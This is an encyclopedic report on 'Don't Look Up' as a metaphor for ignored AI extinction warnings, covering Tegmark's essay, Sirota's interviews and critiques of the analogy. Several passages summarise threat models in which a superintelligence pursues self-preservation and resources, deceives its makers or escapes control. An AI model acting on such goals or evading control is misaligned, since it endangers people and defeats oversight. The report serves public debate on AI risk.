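# "Don't Look Up" as a metaphor for ignored warnings about AI

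## The film, its climate message and its first readings as a story about extinction

When people say of AI that "we are living in *Don't Look Up*", they mean that society is treating warnings about advanced AI the way the characters in Adam McKay's 2021 film treat warnings about a comet. In the film, two astronomers find that the comet will kill everyone, and politicians, television hosts and much of the public shrug, joke or look for a way to profit from it. In this report, "the comet comparison" means this claim about AI.

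People who compare the film to ignored warnings about AI believe that AI carries an extinction risk, meaning a chance that it kills all humans. They are mostly thinking of systems at or beyond the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a human can. The step after AGI is superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. They fear that somebody will build a superintelligence before anybody knows how to align it, which means making its goals and behaviour match what people want.

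McKay intended the film to be about climate change, but within weeks viewers were applying it to AI.

### The plot

Kate Dibiasky, a doctoral student in astronomy at Michigan State University, discovers a comet. Her supervisor, Randall Mindy, calculates that it will hit Earth in about six months. The comet is up to nine kilometres across, which is big enough to cause a mass extinction. Teddy Oglethorpe, who runs NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office (a real office), confirms the result and takes Dibiasky and Mindy to the White House.

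President Janie Orlean wants to know how much the news will hurt her. The midterm elections are close, so she decides to "sit tight and assess" until the vote is over. Her son, who is also her chief of staff, says he is bored. The astronomers then go on a breakfast television show, where the hosts discuss the end of the world in the same cheerful tone as a celebrity romance. Dibiasky loses her temper on air and becomes a meme.

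Then Orlean changes her mind, partly because astronomers at more prestigious universities have checked the orbit and partly because a scandal over her Supreme Court nominee is hurting her in the polls. She announces a mission to knock the comet off course with nuclear weapons. The rockets launch successfully, but she calls them back mid-flight because Peter Isherwell, one of her biggest donors and the billionaire head of a technology company called BASH, has discovered that the comet contains minerals worth trillions of dollars. BASH now plans to break the comet into pieces and collect them from the ocean, using technology that no outside scientist has reviewed.

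The public splits between people who want the comet destroyed, people who want the jobs that mining it will bring, and people who deny it exists. Dibiasky campaigns against the mining plan until the administration threatens her into silence. Mindy becomes the government's science adviser and promotes the plan until he asks Isherwell an awkward technical question and Isherwell turns on him. By the time the comet is visible, the scientists are campaigning under the slogan "Just Look Up", and Orlean is telling her supporters "Don't Look Up". Russia, India and China prepare their own deflection mission, but it explodes on takeoff. BASH's attempt also fails. Orlean, Isherwell and other members of the elite escape on a spaceship. Mindy turns down two places on board and spends the last evening with his family and friends before the comet strikes.

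### What McKay and Sirota meant by it

McKay directed the film, wrote the screenplay and shares the story credit with David Sirota, a journalist who had worked for Senator Bernie Sanders. Both were open about the film's subject, society's inaction on the climate crisis. In *Adam McKay sticks to his vision and blows up the world*, McKay (2022) recalled spending a year looking for a way to tell that story.

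McKay described his false starts on a podcast, which Roberts (2022) transcribed in full in *"Don't Look Up" director Adam McKay on the challenges of making movies*. One was an epic without dialogue, set three or four centuries from now among the survivors of climate collapse. Another was about a war against the nations and corporations that refuse to stop emitting carbon. McKay worried that audiences would see the first as just another dystopia. Then Sirota joked that the climate situation was like a disaster film in which an asteroid is coming and nobody cares. McKay laughed and moved on, but a couple of weeks later he found he was still thinking about it. He has called the comet a "Clark Kent-level disguise for climate". He said he knew they had a film when he and Sirota thought of having the mission aborted for profit.

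The ending mattered to McKay as much as the premise. Several studio heads turned the script down, and one said it was unfilmable unless he changed the ending, which he refused to do. Hollywood had been giving audiences happy endings for decades, and he told Roberts he had started to wonder whether people were watching climate change the same way, expecting someone to fix it. He said the ending was test audiences' favourite part.

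Sirota was careful about how far the allegory went. A comet is not climate change, he conceded to a reporter in Hiar (2022), in *Meet the Bernie vet and comet hunter behind ‘Don’t Look Up’*, and the film was there to show up the obstacles to climate action, leaving aside most of the science and the unequal effects of warming. He liked the comet because it is physical and nobody can sensibly dispute it. But the hope he expressed for the film was a general one. He wanted officials who receive dire warnings from scientists and experts to remember it, and to feel a pang at the thought of becoming the character who makes the irresponsible decision. Nothing in that is specific to climate. (Sirota's remarks on AI came later.)

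*Don't Look Up* was well enough known for people to use its title as shorthand. It premiered in New York on 5 December 2021, opened in a limited number of cinemas on 10 December and reached Netflix on 24 December. Netflix's *Top 10 Week of Dec 20* gives 111.03 million hours of viewing for the opening weekend. Netflix's *Global Top 10* (2022) gives 152.29 million for the following week, then a record for a single week. The film made the top ten in 94 countries that week and came first in all of them except India and Nigeria. Nearly four years later it was still fourth among the service's most popular films, with 171.4 million views in its first 91 days, according to Lee's *Have You Watched All of Netflix’s Top 10 Most Popular Movies?* (2025). Critics liked it much less than audiences did. Roberts gives scores on the review site Rotten Tomatoes of 55 per cent from critics and 78 per cent from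 the public.

All those viewers had to supply the climate message themselves. Little (2022), in *The science communication of Don't Look Up*, observed, almost correctly, that the film never mentions the climate emergency. The script does name it once among other dangers, at the first White House meeting, when President Orlean grumbles about how many briefings she has had on the end of the world and lists warnings she has stopped listening to. *Movie review*, an essay on LessWrong (a discussion site where the dangers of AI are a standing topic), quotes her examples, which include "Car exhaust killing the atmosphere" followed by "rogue AI".

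### From climate to extinction in general

The first reading besides climate change was Covid. McKay had written the script before the pandemic, but the film came out in the middle of the Omicron wave. In *Don't Look Up*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2022) called the film a powerful metaphor for climate change and extended it to the pandemic in the same sentence. McKay told Roberts that about 60 to 65 per cent of viewers thought of the climate straight away and another 25 to 35 per cent thought of Covid, with some overlap. These figures are rough, since they are his impressions from test screenings and Twitter.

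McKay did not mind wider readings of the film. He thought it fair to say that it was about how people react to crises they could fix. His other examples of such crises were the threat to American democracy, income inequality, opioid deaths and gun deaths, and did not include AI.

People were already discussing the film as a story about extinction before it came out. The Effective Altruism Forum is the message board of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think that preventing human extinction is a large part of the answer. In a post there on 18 November 2021, titled *Don't Look Up*, Linch (2021) judged from the trailer alone that no fictional film about such risks had looked better. One commenter imagined a final scene in which Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, reads out his estimates of the chance of catastrophe from each source over the next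 hundred years. Linch worried that a crude popular version might make the ideas look silly, as had already happened to AI safety when people reduced it to *Terminator*. Another commenter, Khorton, guessed that the film might "give people language to describe their experiences". People would say that the early days of Covid had been just like the film, and then that they saw the same thing happening with some other risk, as people do when they compare AI to the comet.

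Tyler Austin Harper read the film as a story about extinction in a December 2021 essay for Slate, which Mother Jones reprinted as *If You Think “Don’t Look Up” Is Just an Allegory About Climate*. Harper accepted the climate reading, but complained that once viewers settle on what an allegory is about, they can stop noticing what else is in it. He thought they were missing that humanity faces extinction on several fronts, including nuclear tension, supervolcanoes, pandemics and "malevolent artificial intelligence". Academics call these existential risks, a term that also covers a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. Harper thought most of them were badly neglected. He borrowed Ord's example that the Biological Weapons Convention, which is supposed to prevent biological warfare, has a smaller annual budget than the average American McDonald's.

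The essay mentions AI only in those three words. Harper spends much longer on Isherwell, and that discussion comes closest to what people would later say about AI companies. He admired the film for making Isherwell a believer, a man who talks about ending poverty and the evolution of the species and is hurt when somebody calls him a businessman. Harper saw in him real technology billionaires who want to save humanity and expect to make a great deal of money doing it. He was glad that some of them paid for research on extinction. But he was bothered by how hard it is to separate the two motives, and by what might happen when the interests of the species and those of big business diverge.

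Matthew Yglesias was blunter about the climate reading. In *“Don't Look Up” and the cinema of existential risk*, a January 2022 issue of his newsletter Slow Boring, he wrote that he had rarely seen such a gap between what the makers of a work say it is about and what a plain reading suggests. He argued that the film leaves out what makes climate change hard. Addressing it means changing things now to prevent harm that falls largely in the future and on other countries, and even committed environmentalists fight each other over nuclear power and carbon capture. In his account, climate change has no simple fix that everyone is refusing to use, while the comet threat nearly does, since NASA mostly needs a clear mandate and money to track comets.

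Yglesias therefore took the film as a story about dangers that arrive suddenly and do enormous damage, such as comets, supervolcanoes and pandemics. He thought the satire of the media worked much better for these than for the climate, which newspapers cover a good deal. Supervolcanoes have no constituency and don't fit any dispute between the parties, and a candidate who went on *Meet the Press* to call them a top priority would be laughed at. Threats of this kind sound weird, he wrote, and so does anyone who talks about them a lot. He never mentioned AI, though he referred readers to *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk. A few days later, the journalist Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter listed climate, Covid and existential risk in general as the possible interpretations, and Wright sided with Yglesias.

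People who already worried about extinction readily took the film to be about extinction risks in general. Scott Alexander began *Movie Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, by calling it "primarily a movie about existential risk" before turning to its politics. Nicholas Kross wrote that the comet could stand for the danger of superintelligence, as well as for climate catastrophe or nuclear war.

The LessWrong review that quotes Orlean's list discussed AI in the most detail. It divides the film at the point where she calls back the rockets. In the first part the danger is simple, and the authorities launch a working mission after a good deal of stupidity. In the second part some of the players can make a fortune by accepting a higher chance that everyone dies, and the authorities fail to overcome this problem. The reviewer thought the second part was much closer to the dangers humanity is likely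 to face, above all AGI. The reviewer did not find Isherwell a good likeness of actual billionaires, many of whom do worry about extinction, and thought he made more sense as a symbol of the pull of money in general. On that reading he also represents a startup that builds AGI because of what it will be worth, under a chief executive who assumes that somebody can always turn it off. The reviewer also warned that some of these lessons might be based only on fiction.

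A commenter under the review found the whole film "far more applicable to AI than climate change" because humanity gets a miraculous piece of luck and wastes it. A scandal unrelated to the comet pushes Orlean into launching the rockets, which should have saved the world. As an AI equivalent, the commenter imagined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, putting someone with a proper security mindset in charge, building a safe AGI, and then releasing the source code.

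The AI reading is about as old as the film, but it became common in 2023, when the physicist Max Tegmark published an essay in TIME that put AI in the comet's place.

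## The case that the film describes the response to AI

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation whose president is Tegmark. The institute had just called on laboratories to stop training more powerful AI models for at least six months and until safety rules or methods existed. Doocy asked whether the government would regulate AI. According to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project, Jean-Pierre pointed to principles that the administration had released the previous October and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

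Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation in Berkeley that works on the dangers of superintelligence. The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in TIME that week. Without an indefinite pause, as Doocy put it, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Would she agree that this did not sound good? The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. It sounded crazy, Doocy said, but was it? She replied that there was a comprehensive process in place. He asked whether President Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware, and she said she did not want to get ahead of the administration's findings. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in all, thanked Doocy for the drama and moved on. (That was a Thursday. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, and Mediaite's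 *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* both put it on the Friday.)

*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, cites the laughter at the White House briefing as an example of how people first react to the idea of extinction, and adds that ridicule makes other people less willing to raise it. The page does not mention the film. Liron Shapira connected the two in *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, an interview with Sirota from early 2026. He played the clip of the briefing and, a few minutes later, the film's breakfast television scene, in which a host hopes that the comet will hit his ex-wife's house.

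In both scenes people hear that everyone may die and respond to how it was said. But Doocy was half joking, and his deadpan questions invited the laugh, whereas Dibiasky is serious when she loses her temper on air. Jean-Pierre also said the administration was taking AI very seriously, though she gave no sign of having considered whether Yudkowsky might be right.

### Tegmark's thirteen responses

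In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published on 25 April, Tegmark (2023) asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. He wrote that people might expect a mission to deflect it. Half of AI researchers, he said, give AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, but the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation. He took the figure from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, to which most of the researchers contacted did not reply.

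Someone who thinks AI will probably not kill us can still accept the whole argument, since nobody would ignore an asteroid with a one in ten chance of hitting Earth.

Tegmark wrote that the film was very popular with his scientific colleagues, who found it a relief after years of people ignoring their advice. He knew that McKay had meant it as a satire about the climate, but thought it "an even better parody" of the reaction to AI. As evidence, he lists thirteen things that people say about AI, each reworded as a remark about an asteroid, though he never directly compares the reaction to AI with the reaction to climate change. The remarks fall into six groups.

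| Kind of response | Tegmark's wording |
|---|---|
| Denial | "There is no asteroid"; "The asteroid will stop before hitting us"; "The asteroid will almost stop"; "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" |
| Delay | "It won't hit us for a long time"; "We've already taken all necessary precautions" |
| Distraction | "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems"; "Don't talk about the asteroid" |
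| Profit | "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" |
| Rivalry | "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" |
| Fatalism | "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid"; "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life"; "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" |

The plainest denial is that AGI is impossible because intelligence involves something mysterious that only brains can have. Tegmark calls this carbon chauvinism. He answers that intelligence is information processing, and that it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon atoms do it. He invites anyone who disagrees to say publicly which tasks AI will never manage. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, a news report on the essay, Harrison Dupré did not find this Tegmark's most convincing passage and pointed out that plenty of experts thought AGI was far off or would never come.

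Tegmark spends more effort on people who expect AGI but assume that progress will more or less stop there. He answers them with an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Suppose a machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better one than we can, that one can design a still better one, and so on. Each round needs fewer people, and eventually none, so the time between rounds could shrink from years to weeks or hours. Tegmark thinks the process ends only at the physical limit on computing, around a quadrillion quintillion times what today's hardware can do.

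He often heard the objection that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are unlikely to improve themselves quickly. He replied that Good never assumed the machine would keep the same design. Humans got from caves to computers by inventing printing, universities and companies, not by growing larger brains. He argued that much better designs for AI must be possible, because Einstein's brain ran on 12 watts and was better at physics than GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time) after learning from far less data.

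The last form of denial is the claim that a superintelligence would be harmless because it would not be conscious, would be kind, or would remain a tool. Tegmark thinks the danger is competence combined with goals that differ from ours. People drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they were smarter than the rhino and had other uses for its habitat and horns, not because they hated it. He argues that almost any open-ended goal would give a superintelligence a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, and that our extinction could be a side effect that we could predict no better than the rhinos could.

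Tegmark illustrates delay with the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He contrasts Ng with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who used to expect general-purpose AI (AGI) in 20 to 50 years but had recently changed that to 20 or less. Forecasters on a prediction site expected superintelligence within a year of AGI. Tegmark wrote that this made superintelligence a more pressing matter than most people's retirement planning. Evidence since then has supported him. In 2026 Shapira, who had been a software engineer for 20 years, told Sirota that AI now wrote his code and he just managed it.

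Tegmark also did not think that anyone had taken precautions. He listed four things that the industry had done with powerful AI even though the conventional wisdom had warned against them: teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, letting outsiders build it into their own programs, and starting an arms race.

Some people say that talk of extinction distracts from other harms, including discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and disinformation. Tegmark wants more attention to these harms too, but he compares the complaint to refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. He suspects that fear keeps many people quiet, since companies are afraid of regulation and researchers are afraid of losing their funding. As an example, he cites a statement on AI risks, signed by present and past presidents of the largest AI society, that never mentions superintelligence.

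Of the objections, Tegmark traces the one about profit directly to the film, where Orlean gives up a working mission for the comet's minerals. He agrees that superintelligence could be enormously valuable and might end disease and poverty. But it can do so only if it is aligned, so he does not see the potential gain as a reason to skip alignment work.

When he argued for a pause, the objection he heard most was that China would win if America stopped. He doubted that six months would decide the contest, and he thought it a mistake to ask which country would win, because the only winner would be a superintelligence that nobody controls. He tells fatalists that not trying guarantees failure, that there is still time to slow down, and that people who think humanity deserves to die have no right to decide that for everyone else. The essay ends with the film's slogan, "Just look up!"

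The comparison is most persuasive about profit and rivalry, because people with these motives can accept Tegmark's 10 per cent figure and still continue developing AI. It describes denial accurately only if the arguments about superintelligence are right. If they are wrong, the people he calls deniers have considered the warning and correctly rejected it.

### How others took it up

Some readers immediately saw that the essay could help persuade people. *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended it for people new to the subject because everybody understands that an asteroid with a 10 per cent chance of killing humanity is bad. The writer also hoped that the essay would be harder to answer than earlier arguments. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, liked to compare making AI safe to making aeroplanes safe, a comparison that does not work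 for an asteroid.

Others used the film to argue about what governments would do. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, another post on the forum, assumed that world governments would get together and produce a plan if a meteor had a 10 per cent chance of destroying all life. A commenter who wanted a global moratorium on AGI was less sure, and said the situation was straight out of *Don't Look Up*. Tegmark had also relied on the intuition that people would obviously act on an asteroid, but the commenter took from the film the lesson that they might not.

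Governments were holding international summits on AI by February 2025, but Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, still thought the comparison with the film applied. Writing in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard about that month's summit in Paris, he saw plenty of public relations and power struggles but no concrete action. That same week, it had emerged that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told President Trump that AGI could arrive during his term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted superintelligence by 2027 at the latest.

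Ginis attributed this to competition between states. Britain's summit in 2023 had still been about fundamental risks, but in Paris people wanted to know who would get AI, control it and stay ahead. Reducing the risks requires countries to cooperate, he argued, but countries compete over anything they regard as a strategic asset, and once they treat AI companies as national assets, they regulate them less and tell the public less. Tegmark described this response as making the asteroid hit the US first, and by 2025 it was close to official policy.

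Ginis also blamed the scientists, who disagreed about the danger. Some feared criminals and authoritarian states, some feared AI systems that act on their own, some feared AI that becomes too intelligent, and sceptics thought the rest were exaggerating. All these camps were well represented in Paris, so politicians could pick whichever account suited them. Dibiasky and Mindy face no comparable split among astronomers.

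### What Sirota makes of it

In spring 2023, Sirota interviewed Tegmark on the podcast of his news outlet, The Lever, and told listeners that Tegmark had likened AI to the film Sirota had created with McKay. Sirota said he had been terrified of AI since he saw *The Terminator*, but he stressed that private companies were doing most of the work to build it. In his experience, they rarely put the public good ahead of profit unless regulation or public pressure made them.

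Shapira, who hosts a podcast called Doom Debates, pressed Sirota much harder in 2026. Shapira asks every guest for their P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI, or any other cause under discussion, will lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. His own is 50 per cent. He told Sirota that he was in the position of the film's scientists, except that they had six months left and he had perhaps a few years. He added that he was passing on the same warning that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of modern AI) and many people inside the AI companies were giving.

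Sirota agreed that the warning should be "front of mind". The politics made him feel that he was living inside his own film. He said politicians were barely talking about AI, and when they did, it was the Trump administration trying to deregulate it and stop states from passing their own rules. He called that insane. He thought nobody was listening because there was a lot of money to be made in the short term and because people argued that China would build AI if America did not. He was encouraged, however, that the Senate overwhelmingly rejected the attempt to overrule the states when it came to a public vote.

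He did not fully agree with Shapira, though. He said he was no technologist and did not feel qualified to judge how real the prospect of superintelligence was. He suspected that companies predicting huge job losses were partly selling a story to investors. He put his P(doom) well above 10 per cent, but that figure covered dangers of every kind, and he was then more worried about nuclear war than AI. He said he was "not a doomer" because humanity had held nuclear weapons for 80 years without destroying itself, and he believed that clever people could still build an off switch for AI. He repeated, as he often does, that he and McKay meant the film as a caution and not as a prophecy. He thought humanity had not yet reached the dinner table of the final scene, but that it might.

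Sirota endorses the comparison as a description of politics, a subject he knows well, but does not claim that AI is a threat like the comet. He told Shapira that the film is not necessarily about climate change, the pandemic or AI, and is really about whether a society can still focus on what matters.

Shapira thought AI was in one respect a harder problem than climate change, which the film was made to address. The world can replace fossil fuels with solar or geothermal power and give up little. Not building AI is a simple remedy, but nothing can replace AI, and he expected everyone, including armies, to want it. This is much more like the second half of the film, when the comet has become valuable, than the first.

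McKay does not seem to have said publicly whether he thinks the film fits AI. He has kept working on climate change, and in 2023 he founded Yellow Dot Studios, a non-profit that makes films about the climate emergency (Hickman, 2024, *The Carbon Brief Interview*). When he discussed the film with Rogers (2025) in *Why director Adam McKay believes we need humor to stave off disaster*, he still related it to climate change.

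### The film's roles and their counterparts

People who make the comparison match each of the main characters to a real counterpart. The scientists are the easiest to match. Hinton and Bengio have the standing that Dibiasky lacks, and Hinton has said that he is concerned about whether his children and his friends' children will survive. Speaking up has also been risky. PauseAI quotes Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, saying that to admit being worried was "almost dangerous from a career perspective". But unlike the film's astronomers, who had no part in creating the comet, Bengio helped to build the technology he now warns about, and he has said that his ego made it hard for him to see the danger earlier.

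President Orlean's decision to "sit tight and assess" sounds similar to Jean-Pierre's wish not to get ahead of her findings. The World Economic Forum's *5 key messages in Netflix's 'Don't Look Up'* (2022) treated Orlean's line as a form of science denial, in which politicians ask for more evidence about the climate when they already have an overwhelming amount. Jean-Pierre's response is harder to call denial, because the evidence in her case was largely expert opinion about machines that did not exist yet. The Trump administration's campaign against state regulation is closer to Orlean's later decision to call back the rockets to suit a donor.

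The television hosts stand for the press. The New Republic, which reviewed the film as a climate allegory, accused the press of driving a culture of distraction. Tegmark had a slightly different complaint about AI, that mainstream journalists mostly avoided superintelligence. Sirota's complaint was about the audience. He recalled that *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a computer with control of nuclear weapons, frightened President Reagan, and that Congress passed laws on computer security soon afterwards. He said "we certainly tried" to do the same, but he finds it hard to imagine a film having that effect now, when people cannot agree on what the big problems are.

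Shapira showed Sirota a montage that cuts between the billionaire Isherwell's side of the film and real footage about AI. The footage includes an estimate that AGI is worth $15 quadrillion, and a character in the film values the comet at almost $140 trillion. AI executives promise rapid cures for cancer and heart disease, and Isherwell promises an end to poverty. Sirota thought the montage was accurate, and said that the conversations the film satirises are really happening. Some of the effect comes from the editing, because the $15 quadrillion estimate is by Stuart Russell, a professor who has spent years warning about AI and who used the figure to explain why companies invest so much.

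The montage ends with Altman's line that the bad outcome is "lights out for all of us". Isherwell never says anything so frank. Tegmark, who quotes the same remark, believed that the heads of the AI companies had the best intentions but could not resist the pressure to keep going, because none of them could pause alone. That makes them more like the Isherwell Harper described, a sincere man whose motives are impossible to separate from his business, than a simple profiteer.

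The public is the hardest group to match to the film. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk about AI risk, found little strong evidence that prominent warnings had made people more interested in regulating AI. One reason it gives is that people everywhere avoid reminders of their own death, which resembles the refusal to look up in the film. But Sirota pointed to polls in which the public distrusts big technology companies and dislikes AI, partly because of electricity bills. In the film, Orlean's supporters turn on her only once they can see the comet for themselves. Sirota took hope from the number of voters who already feel that something is going wrong, even if they are not thinking of extinction.

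## The case against the comparison

### Who gets to be the astronomer

People who liken the AI situation to *Don't Look Up* also cast themselves as the astronomers. The role is flattering because, in the film, the astronomers are right and nearly everyone who argues with them is stupid, greedy or cowardly.

In his *Movie Review* of January 2022, Scott Alexander wrote that the film contradicts itself about almost everything except that the comet is "an easy question". Near the end, men in red caps chant "Don't look up!" beneath a plainly visible comet, and Alexander thought the scene invited viewers to feel cleverer than the crowd. He had long advised people not to spend much time on questions like whether the Earth is flat, because doing so teaches them to assume that every answer is obvious and that anyone who adds a complication is arguing in bad faith. He recommended practising on hard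 questions with smart people on both sides, such as when AGI will happen.

Viewers who know nothing about orbits have to decide whom to trust about the comet, and Alexander could not find a consistent rule for that in the film. The head of NASA tells the public not to worry, Nobel laureates endorse Isherwell's mining plan, and Mindy advertises it on television. Dibiasky keeps telling the truth and ends up bagging groceries. Alexander wrote that the moral, taken literally, is to believe a supermarket worker who says that every scientist is lying. That would be terrible advice about vaccines, and everyone else seemed to think the moral was to believe experts.

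Alexander still ended by saying that a metaphorical comet was coming and that a technology executive was wrong to tell people not to worry. He did not say what the comet was. He expected half of his readers to disagree with him, and he did not think any rule about whom to trust would settle the matter.

Wright (2022), in *Don't Look Down! (A review of Don't Look Up)*, replied to Alexander by name. He thought it simpler to assume that McKay meant what the film appears to say, that ordinary people distrust elites and the elites deserve it. Besides the scientists and the billionaire, the film mocks a newspaper that looks exactly like The New York Times and a pop star who gives money to manatee sanctuaries. Wright added that McKay supports Bernie Sanders, who has more sympathy for Trump's voters than most politicians on the left. Other readers made similar points, and in *Highlights From The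 Comments On "Don't Look Up"* Alexander said they had partly convinced him. He wrote that he mostly objected to people who interpret the film glibly, and that he could not prove such people existed.

Wright's reply clears McKay of despising ordinary people. But Wright excuses hardly anyone in the film except Dibiasky, her skateboarder boyfriend and Mindy's wife, and people who warn about AI tend to cast themselves as Dibiasky.

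Critics have mostly directed the charge of flattery at the film and its admirers, but some of it also fits people who apply the film to AI. Shapira told Sirota that a P(doom) in double digits put him in "the sane zone", which suggests that people with lower estimates are not quite sane. Ginis ended his article on the Paris summit by telling readers to look up, shortly after explaining that the experts there disagreed about the danger. Avent, in *Look up*, noticed that viewers were so sure they understood the film's criticism that they sat back and nodded along or rolled their eyes, which is the reaction McKay was satirising.

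A warning about AI can be right even if the person giving it is vain. But the comparison makes disagreement count as evidence, because anyone who rejects the warning resembles the characters in the film who dismiss the comet. Deferring to experts doesn't settle the matter, because Hinton and Bengio support the warning while LeCun and Ng reject it.

### Whether anyone can calculate the risk

Astronomers can calculate a comet's path. In a LessWrong discussion of the film, one reader contrasted a confirmed threat like a comet with extinction from AI, which experts still dispute. The reader argued that the debate would be unnecessary if the models behind it could be tested. Another reader thought the film could teach us little about real risks because they differ so much from the comet in visibility, timescale and certainty.

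People can put a number on the risk from comets. In a comment under Alexander's review, John Schilling, who had given a conference presentation on deflecting comets, put the chance of a 10-kilometre comet hitting the Earth in any given year at about one in a hundred million.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI as reliably as the risk from asteroids. Forecasters usually estimate a risk from similar past events, as car insurers do, or deduce it from a reliable theory. For asteroids they can do both. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer with size, so they can extrapolate to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For extinction caused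 by AI, there are no similar past events and no reliable theory. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether somebody will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks are accurate, because someone could exaggerate every such risk and still score very well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which of them is better, and under another, around a trillion.

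Tegmark's asteroid comparison does not address the objection of some critics, who agree that a 10 per cent risk of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority but deny that anyone has grounds for that figure. They think a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough to do so. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to make extinction more likely.

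One of their readers reasonably asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. An estimate can be unreliable without being low, and a government told that an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth was "perhaps 10 per cent, perhaps nothing" would at least buy more telescopes. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts let people check who has been right about AI progress.

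More telescopes might not help with AI, though. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind in response to evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much better one theory predicted the evidence than its rival did. Each new observation of an asteroid fits some orbits much better than others, so astronomers who start far apart soon agree. Suppose one person expects AI to deceive its makers and eventually kill everyone, while another expects institutions to keep it safe. If both theories predicted everything so far equally well, the ratio is 1, and somebody who began at nine to one in favour of doom stays there. Some evidence can even increase their disagreement, such as the essay's example of a new model that finds many unknown security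 flaws.

A commenter objected with a story about aliens whose planet no meteor has ever struck. When they see one the size of the Moon coming, they are right to worry because they know physics. The commenter thought people could likewise learn a great deal about AI from what they know about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. The author replied that the aliens understand the mechanism, whereas people are still arguing about the mechanism for AI. The author proposed that both sides agree in advance on warning signs they would interpret the same way.

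The argument works well for whether a superintelligence would turn on us, since nobody has built one. It works less well for how soon one might arrive, because people have made predictions about that, and events can prove those predictions wrong.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the assumptions behind arguments that AI could cause human extinction. It calls for less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society builds AI into its institutions.

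The danger from AI is also hard to see, which can count in favour of the comparison. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, a September 2026 article, Mudd borrowed an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. People can at least picture nuclear war as mushroom clouds. They discuss losing control of a superintelligence in terms of probabilities and alignment failures, and Mudd thought they could do so while barely picturing anything. In the film, by contrast, most people do come round once the comet is too close to ignore, as *Don't Look Up film review* points out.

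### Who made the comet

Unlike climate change, the comet in "Don't Look Up" is not a by-product of people making money, which Physics World raised as a flaw in the film's climate allegory. The mismatch is worse with AI, because companies are building it on purpose and some of the loudest warnings come from their own staff.

In the film, nobody at BASH publicly warns about the dangers of the company's work, as people at Anthropic have. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* that current employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

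An article in Salon (2024) accused the people giving the warnings of starting the race to build AGI. It argued that they had popularised the idea in books and at conferences, that many of them had gone to work for the leading companies, and that they had done more to speed up AGI than the people who openly want it faster. If that is right, they resemble Mindy during his time as Isherwell's spokesman more than they resemble Dibiasky. That would count seriously against their judgement, but it wouldn't show that they are wrong about the danger.

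The film's astronomers also have a plan, whereas the pause letter asked for time to work one out. A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was the real disagreement between McKay and people who work on extinction risks. In the film, the solution exists and politicians abandon it. The reviewer wrote that physicists more or less understand how to deflect an asteroid, but computer scientists do not know how to align an AI. Forlini (2026) similarly complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do.

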